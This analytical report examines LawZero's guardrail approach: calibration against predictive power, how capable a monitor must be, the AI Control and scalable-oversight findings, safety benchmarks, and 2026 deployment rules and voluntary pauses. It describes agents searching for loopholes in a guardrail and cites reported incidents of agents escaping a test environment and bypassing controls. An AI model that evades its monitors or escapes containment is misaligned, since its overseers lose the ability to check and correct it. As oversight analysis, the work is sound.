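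Mathematically, the safety guarantees are partly separate from predictive power. The C × R limit applies at every stage of training, so if its assumptions hold, it covers a partly trained predictor as well as a finished one. A predictor that gives every statement the same probability also satisfies consequence invariance and has no hidden agenda, although it is useless. A predictor can therefore be free of hidden goals without being accurate, but it needs accuracy to recognise a harmful action.

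A guardrail can be perfectly calibrated and still lack the predictive power to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 actions an agent proposes are harmful. A guardrail that assigns every action a 10% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it can only block all of them or none. A second guardrail, with more predictive power, assigns a 46% probability to 200 actions, 92 of which are harmful, and a 1% probability to the other 800, 8 of which are harmful. It is just as well calibrated, and by blocking the 200 it stops 92 of the 100 harmful actions.

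How much predictive power would help an agent depends on the harm being predicted. In the slot machine experiment, knowing the hidden list revealed both which arms would pay and which would explode. The researchers built in that connection to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. Knowing which commands permanently delete a database is narrower and would do little to help an agent write a legal brief.

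Some of the research helps only with safety. Choosing α, setting margins for error and deciding when to refuse an answer all affect how a guardrail uses its predictions, without improving them. The same is true of the 2024 paper's result on tampering. Suppose a guardrail learns from a log of accidents. The theories "an accident happened" and "the log records an accident" fit the data equally well until somebody falsifies the log. Bengio and colleagues show that a guardrail with a low enough α will very probably keep both theories while the log is accurate. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

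The other open problems in that paper are harder to separate from capability. The guardrail needs fast ways to estimate how probable each theory is and to search for the most worrying plausible one. The researchers expect to train neural networks for both. Faster and more accurate inference over theories would help with almost any kind of reasoning. A group that followed this safeguard could therefore make progress for a while, but would eventually have to improve general prediction to finish the guardrail.

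### How capable a guardrail has to be

The safeguard allows as much predictive power as a guardrail needs, but Bengio has described that amount in different ways. When LawZero launched in June 2025, he told the Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Yet in the same interview he warned that an agent could find a loophole in a monitor less smart than itself. When Wiblin suggested that an equally capable guardrail would double the cost of computing, Bengio said this was roughly right.

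The statements can be consistent if "smart" means good at judging the actions in question. A chess program runs on a phone and beats every human player, because it does only one thing. A guardrail for a bank could likewise model fraud in detail without covering unrelated subjects such as poetry.

A guardrail that specialises in predicting harm works best when the harm is visible in the action itself, as when an agent tries to transfer a customer's savings to an unknown account. It works less well when it has to understand the agent's work. If an agent writes 5,000 lines of code with a hidden flaw, the guardrail must understand the code nearly as well as the agent does. If a research plan becomes dangerous only at its tenth step, the guardrail would have to predict the first nine. Predicting harm from actions like these takes the same knowledge as doing the work, so specialising hardly reduces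 the knowledge the guardrail needs.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how a gap in ability affects oversight. The researchers had language models play games in which one model oversees another, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would score about 9% of the points. The estimates were 52% for debate, 14% for the deception game Mafia, 10% for spotting flaws planted in code and 9% for a wargame. These were general models, so a specialised guardrail might do better, but the low figure for code suggests that a guardrail cannot be much less capable at that kind of work than the system it checks.

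A weaker guardrail can still be useful if it has other advantages. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write code that sometimes contained a hidden flaw, and used the weaker GPT-3.5 and a little human checking to catch it. This combination did considerably better than simple baselines.

A guardrail's independence also helps. Wiblin argued that even a less intelligent guardrail would have the advantage of being separate from the model it monitors, and Bengio agreed. If a company's own monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and LawZero's misses 30%, the two together miss only 3%, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. A guardrail fine-tuned from the same base model as the agent would probably share more of the agent's mistakes.

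If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions at random, an agent that actively looks for loopholes has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful action through in 100 different attempts. The guardrail can shut the agent down after a few rejections, but it has no record of attempts that the agent tests only on its own copy of the guardrail.

Both of Bengio's statements can therefore be true of a guardrail that checks an agent for a short list of recognisable harms, if the agent is not trying to defeat it. If a highly capable agent is trying to defeat the guardrail, the 2025 statement is closer to the truth, and "no more predictive power than necessary" would mean nearly as much as the leading companies have. LawZero's planned agent needs that much predictive power regardless of what a guardrail needs.

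### Narrower guarantees and ARIA's change of plan

Some researchers want safety guarantees without a general predictor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, describes a family of designs with three components, which Bengio and colleagues summarise as a world model, a specification of which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification.

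For an electricity grid, the world model could be a set of equations for how power flows through the lines. The specification could be that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier would check a proof that a proposed control program keeps every line within this limit in every situation the model allows. Such a model would be nearly useless to someone building an office agent, because it describes only the grid.

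ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build systems of this kind. People and AI would write the world model together in a mathematical language. An AI would then propose a control program with a proof, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. The system would switch to a simple backup controller if the real grid stopped behaving like the model.

ARIA's guarantee depends on a proof, and a correct proof is equally good whoever wrote it, so ARIA can use a model it does not trust. LawZero's guarantee depends on the predictor's training, which is why fine-tuning an existing model loses it.

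That helps explain why ARIA could drop its plan for a dedicated machine-learning organisation once general models had improved enough. In late 2025, ARIA decided to put more effort into the mathematical tools, which any capable model could use. It could pursue guarantees and leave general capability to others, much as this safeguard recommends.

Research on safety guarantees could still produce tools that help people build agents. A program that checks proofs automatically can also score a model's attempts at proofs during reinforcement learning. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies already use machine-checked proofs as training data for reasoning. Better tools would let them produce more of this data.

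The larger limitation is that somebody has to write down what counts as harm. Bengio said in the interview that the dominant approach to safe-by-design AI requires a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that such a formula is essentially impossible to write for matters involving people and society. LawZero instead describes harm in ordinary language, and the predictor weighs the possible meanings. When it is unclear which meaning applies, the predictor's estimate moves away from 0 and the guardrail is more likely to block the action. This extends the guardrail to hospitals and offices, but the predictor then needs knowledge of language and people, so it cannot be as narrow as a model of a grid.

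### Measuring safety against capability

A group that wants to favour safety over capability needs to measure both. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika observed that more capable models often do better on safety tests too, so almost any progress can look like safety research. They therefore asked researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, rather than just improve safety. Their list of general capabilities includes prediction and reasoning, which Bengio expects his method to improve.

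*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, checked how closely scores on existing safety tests follow capability. The researchers combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranks on that score and their ranks on each safety test, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

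The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It was above 0.9 for the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, but only about 0.2 for a measure of calibration alone. These differ because the Brier score depends on more than calibration. For guardrails, it also rewards telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so the two in the earlier example would have Brier scores of 0.090 and 0.058 (lower is better) even though they were equally well calibrated. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was about −0.9, meaning that the more capable models were more dangerous.

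A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But a good TruthfulQA score would be weak evidence that LawZero had improved honesty, because a larger ordinary model would probably get one too. The correlations also come from models that companies trained in similar ways, and they might not hold for a model trained with a new method.

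Ren, Agarwal and colleagues followed this with *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count it as lying if it contradicts its earlier answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and every model was openly honest in fewer than half of the cases.

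LawZero could adapt this test for a predictor. For example, it could ask the predictor for the probability that a bridge is safe, then ask again after adding that the engineer will lose her job if the answer is no. The threat to her job isn't evidence about the bridge, so the probability should stay the same. The average change in log-odds across many such questions would measure how much pressure affects the predictor.

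Bengio already plans to compare small models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same data. To apply the Hendrycks and Mazeika rule, LawZero would also need to know how much honesty usually improves with capability. It could find out by testing ordinary models of several sizes. Suppose honesty rises by 4 points for every 10 points of capability. The comparison might then look like this, again with invented scores:

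| Model | Capability | Honesty | Honesty expected at that capability | Extra honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Source labels only | 56 | 63 | 62.4 | 0.6 |
| Full method | 55 | 75 | 62 | 13 |

The full method passes the rule easily, because its gain in capability would explain less than half of its gain in honesty, but the labels alone fail, because nearly all of their benefit is capability. LawZero should therefore apply the rule to each part that somebody could use separately. It should also limit the gain in capability, since otherwise a method could pass with any gain in capability if its gain in honesty were large enough.

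Detecting small differences between models would require repeated training runs. If the random error in each run's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a gain of 1 point could not be distinguished from noise. Five runs of each model would reduce the standard error to about 0.6. This would be easier for LawZero with models of one billion weights than with models of ten billion.

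The guardrail needs its own test, because an honest guardrail could still miss harmful actions. LawZero could train guardrails of increasing size and measure how many harmful actions each one stops while blocking no more than 1% of harmless ones. If guardrails with 1, 3, 8 and 30 billion weights stopped 70%, 88%, 95% and 96% of harmful actions, and customers needed 95%, LawZero would release the one with 8 billion and have no safety reason to build a larger one. LawZero would have to repeat the test whenever companies released a stronger agent, and include agents trained to evade the guardrail. The guardrail would probably need to be larger each time.

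## Joining the research to rules on deploying agents

Secrecy, licences and access controls are meant to keep an idea or a model away from certain people. Rules on deployment limit what agent builders may do with an idea once they have it. Under such rules, a company could still copy LawZero's labels and train a stronger agent, but it could not sell the agent before showing that it was safe.

There are three ways to join research to such rules. A law can require independent evidence of safety before anyone deploys an agent. A research group can hold back a result until particular rules or safeguards exist. Or buyers and insurers can refuse to deal with companies whose agents have no guardrail.

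### Evidence before deployment

Under the first arrangement, a legislature sets a standard and a regulator applies it, normally when a developer releases a model or does a training run above a certain size. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *the case for mandatory pre deployment safety audits*, describes a minimum version with a safety standard, an independent audit against it, a regulator that can block a release, and incident reports afterwards. It would apply to the largest developers first.

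This would spare LawZero from having to prove that a company used its method, which is the hardest part of enforcing a licence or a patent. The regulator would only have to test the agent, regardless of where the ideas came from.

The simplest way to evade such a law is to keep the agent in-house, where a rule triggered by release would not apply. A company with a stronger agent might profit most by using it for its own AI research. When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio which company practice he would most like to stop, he named using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI.

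A company could also submit the parts separately. An honest predictor might easily pass a safety test, and a customer could then turn it into an agent with a short program like the one that rebuilt the database. The law would therefore have to cover whoever assembles the agent and require a new test when they change it.

Compute thresholds can also miss agents built from predictors. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company downloads a predictor that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to turn it into an agent through reinforcement learning. The total is 5.5 × 10²⁵, just over half the threshold, so the law doesn't cover the agent.

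A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules on auditors, partly because those who do the work properly can otherwise lose business to those who don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. All four rely on secure access to information the developer has not published. An auditor would need that access to check consequence invariance.

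### What Bengio proposed in autumn 2026

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, contains his fullest proposal. He said developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance and incident reports. He did not say who would choose the experts or how much evidence would be enough.

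The words "safe to train" matter for spillover because a company would need approval before building the stronger agent, even if it planned to keep the agent in-house. But the experts would have to judge a system that did not exist yet. They could only inspect the training objective, the data and the containment plan, and test smaller versions.

At another UN meeting that month, Bengio said that safety requires more than monitoring or rules on releasing models. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he named three conditions that together create serious risk: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue it, and its environment lets it act. A rule on deployment mostly addresses the third condition, while LawZero's training method addresses the first. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September, Bengio also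 wrote that correcting the behaviour of current agents would take both effective governance and a different way of training them.

Yoshua Bengio was less definite about computing power. In an interview with CBS News that autumn, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for a halt to progress towards systems that nobody is sure how to control. He said this was most urgent for the computing used to train the next generation of models. But he did not specify what kind of regulation was needed, or propose a cap or a licence for chips.

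In the same answer, he warned that models can leak and that people can copy methods. This is a good reason to regulate computing power instead of ideas, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a training method. But a flat cap on computing power would also stop LawZero from training its full-scale agent. A licence based on evidence of safe training would let LawZero continue, though officials would have to judge the evidence as well as count the chips.

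In October Bengio joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, BetaKit, 2026). The signatories called voluntary commitments insufficient and asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, The News International). The American government had already rejected that approach in September, when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time.

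### The rules in December 2026

The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

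These duties apply to models placed on the European market. The Act mostly does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work, unless that work is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The Act does not require approval before release, although the Commission can later restrict or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

The Act also has a gap that could let a company turn a released predictor into an agent without taking on the duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reinforcement learning could use far less. The company might still have duties for particular uses, such as screening job applicants.

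California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models, which few other laws mention. They do not need permission to train or release a model. The plan must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

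New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of state laws. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a frontier developer's June proposal to copy the three states' measures into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The country would have one set of rules, but no state could add a requirement for approval before release.

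The newest rules are in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord covers "training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It therefore nominally covers more of a model's life than most laws do. The accord also says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

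But the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not specify what auditors must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The companies choose their own auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The administration has since put some pressure on the signatories. Officials met them and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

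| Rules | Training | Internal use | Release | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission | Mostly outside | Evaluation and risk reduction | Expected of those who signed the code |
| California | No permission needed | Risk summaries to the state | Published report | Optional |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Published report | Optional |
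| White House accord | Internal controls | Not named | Internal controls | Auditor the company chooses |

None of the rules in the table requires a company to get an independent expert's approval before it trains or releases an agent. According to The News International, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act is already sufficient to address rogue AI. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment, and a test is neither a release nor a product.

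A stricter American law is unlikely soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress, are more likely to pass.

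### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

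These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly. OpenAI paused while competing with several strong rivals, which makes it harder for any company to claim that competition forces it to continue. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that nobody should count on it.

The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would stop to prevent future harm, because they came after the companies' own agents had broken into other people's systems or bypassed controls. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and set its own conditions for resuming. A stronger agent built from LawZero's ideas might cause no incident for a long time, so it would not trigger this kind of pause.

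Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version in February dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. If two companies are level, neither has such a lead, so a policy of this kind would not require either to pause.

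In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that the company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). A long pause would be expensive because Anthropic would still owe most of the money it has committed to computing, even if it wasn't training anything. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part is roughly $414 billion, or $41 billion a year if the payments are even.

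### Releasing a result only when conditions are met

Under the second arrangement, LawZero would decide when to release its work but would tie that decision to an event outside its control. For example, it might promise to share its training code with a frontier developer only after a government institute had tested that developer's agents with a guardrail installed and reported the results.

A condition that depends on a new law would be much harder to use. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. In New York, a law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature voted for it. DeepSeek, by contrast, matched o1 in 130 days. If LawZero waited for a new law, other people would probably have similar labels, and perhaps a similar training objective, long before legislators finished.

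Governments can also weaken a law after LawZero has released the result. A law with a 90% chance of surviving each year intact would have a 59% chance of lasting five years.

LawZero might also abandon its condition if it were running out of money and a developer offered to pay for full-scale training in return for the code. A published condition should therefore name someone who does not depend on LawZero's income to judge whether it has been met. It should also set a review date, because otherwise useful safety work would stay secret forever if the safeguard were never put in place.

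The condition could also delay the regulation it requires. Bengio expects a working demonstration to make regulation easier, so if LawZero kept the demonstration secret until the regulation existed, it might wait indefinitely. LawZero could avoid this by withholding the method but letting public institutes test the system and publish the results, which would give legislators evidence to cite.

Conditions are more practical for a private transfer than for publication. The four-point accord already commits its signatories to an external auditor. LawZero could go further in a contract with one company by requiring an auditor that LawZero accepts, a test of the whole agent, and a retest whenever the company changes the threshold or retrains the policy. The company could still evade these terms by using the ideas in a separate project, but the auditor could look for that.

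### The recombinant DNA precedent

Biologists once applied this kind of condition to a whole field. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people.

In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses. The basic method was already public, and they did not ask anyone to hide it. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

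About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the danger. Harmless experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous had to wait.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. For certain others, scientists needed a strain of bacteria so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive in nature. Nobody had such a strain at the time of Asilomar. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama spent more than a year making one, and the NIH approved it later in 1976. Permission for those experiments had depended on a safeguard that did not yet exist, as the release of LawZero's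 training code would if LawZero withheld it until there was a reliable guardrail.

Several things helped the rules hold. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and in the United States the NIH paid for much of it and could withdraw a scientist's funding. The pause lasted only seven months and covered a short list of experiments. The researchers would have been among the first to catch an infection. Little commercial money was at stake in 1974, two years before the founding of Genentech, which built a business on the technique.

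Not everyone complied. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH relaxed most of its rules over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen, so it is unclear how much harm the rules prevented. But they did control what scientists did with a widely known method.

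Companies already earn large sums from AI agents, and private investors pay for most of the work. No agency can cut off the leading developers' funding the way the NIH can cut off funding for the researchers it supports. Canada and Germany have that power over LawZero, but not over the companies that might copy it. Researchers also don't agree on a short list of experiments to postpone, as they did for recombinant DNA in 1974 and, to some extent, for mirror bacteria. A pause on more capable agents would have no obvious end date, because nobody knows when a guardrail or a safer training method will be good enough.

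In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg argued that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI. Control over computing is probably the closest substitute for the NIH's control over grants, since a government can refuse to let a company build or use a large data centre even if it doesn't fund the company.

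### Buyers and insurers

The third arrangement needs no new law. A hospital, a bank or a government department would buy an agent only if it came with an independently tested guardrail, or an insurer would make one a condition of cover. The requirement would take effect when a new contract was signed or a policy was renewed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that reliability would become "a crucial selling point" as agents spread.

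A buyer's interest in a guardrail depends partly on who pays for an accident. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that American laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices already apply to AI companies, including how they develop their systems. These laws can apply when an agent that a company uses internally damages someone else's property, a case that most of the new laws on releasing models do not address as directly.

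Suppose a bank's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and a guardrail would prevent a quarter of such losses. The guardrail would cut the expected annual loss from $1 million to $750,000, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $250,000 a year for it, and an insurer could offer a discount of about that much.

The calculation fails when a catastrophe would cost far more than the company owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs an agent that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year and it will spend far too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance, which Bengio proposes, would make the company pay more, but few insurers could cover $1 trillion either. The Common Dreams article argues that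 only regulation in advance is useful for harms that nobody can compensate afterwards.

Insurers may also refuse to cover AI agents. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. A company that cannot get cover can still deploy its agents unless the law requires insurance. Such a requirement gives insurers a good deal of influence over which safeguards the company uses.

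A buyer can technically meet a guardrail requirement with little effort by setting the threshold so high that the guardrail almost never blocks anything, or by connecting it to only some of the agent's actions. To prevent this, the contract would have to specify the threshold, the actions covered and the share of test attacks that the guardrail must stop. A developer could also sell guarded agents to banks while using unguarded ones in its own laboratories, where no customer is involved.

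This form helps LawZero by creating demand for the guardrail, so restraint and adoption do not conflict. But it does little to stop a company from using LawZero's ideas to make the underlying agent more capable.

### Whether a safe system would slow deployment

Bengio thinks technical success would help all of these measures. He told 80,000 Hours that many governments are so focused on economic competition that they don't see the risks. If LawZero could demonstrate a safe and competitive system, governments would find it easier to require companies to prove to independent scientists that their systems are safe, because the rule would no longer seem to slow economic growth.

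Some historical evidence supports this. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, said it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals. But legislators do not always wait for a substitute. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut some exhaust gases by about 90%, although they did not yet have a practical way to do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but the full cut came later.

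A working guardrail could also become an argument for deploying agents faster. Bengio said that countries with more reliable technology would have an advantage. Wiblin suggested that they might be able to deploy it more, and Bengio added that they would have something to trade in negotiations. Suppose a guardrail prevents 25% of the serious incidents per agent, and companies respond by running 50% more agents. Total incidents would then rise by 12.5% (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). They would rise whenever the number of agents grew by more than a third.

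Some of those agents would do valuable work, so more deployment is not always a loss. But the calculation only counts incidents of the same severity, and companies might trust guarded agents with power stations or AI research. Companies could also cite LawZero's mathematical guarantee, although it covers only the predictor, not an agent built on it.

Bengio's argument is more convincing if the legal duty comes before companies start to rely on the guardrail. Governments could pass a law today that requires evidence about the whole agent and takes effect on a fixed date, as the American car rules did. LawZero's demonstration would then give companies a way to comply. If the demonstration came first and no law followed, companies could use the guardrail to reassure customers and keep whatever made their agents more capable.
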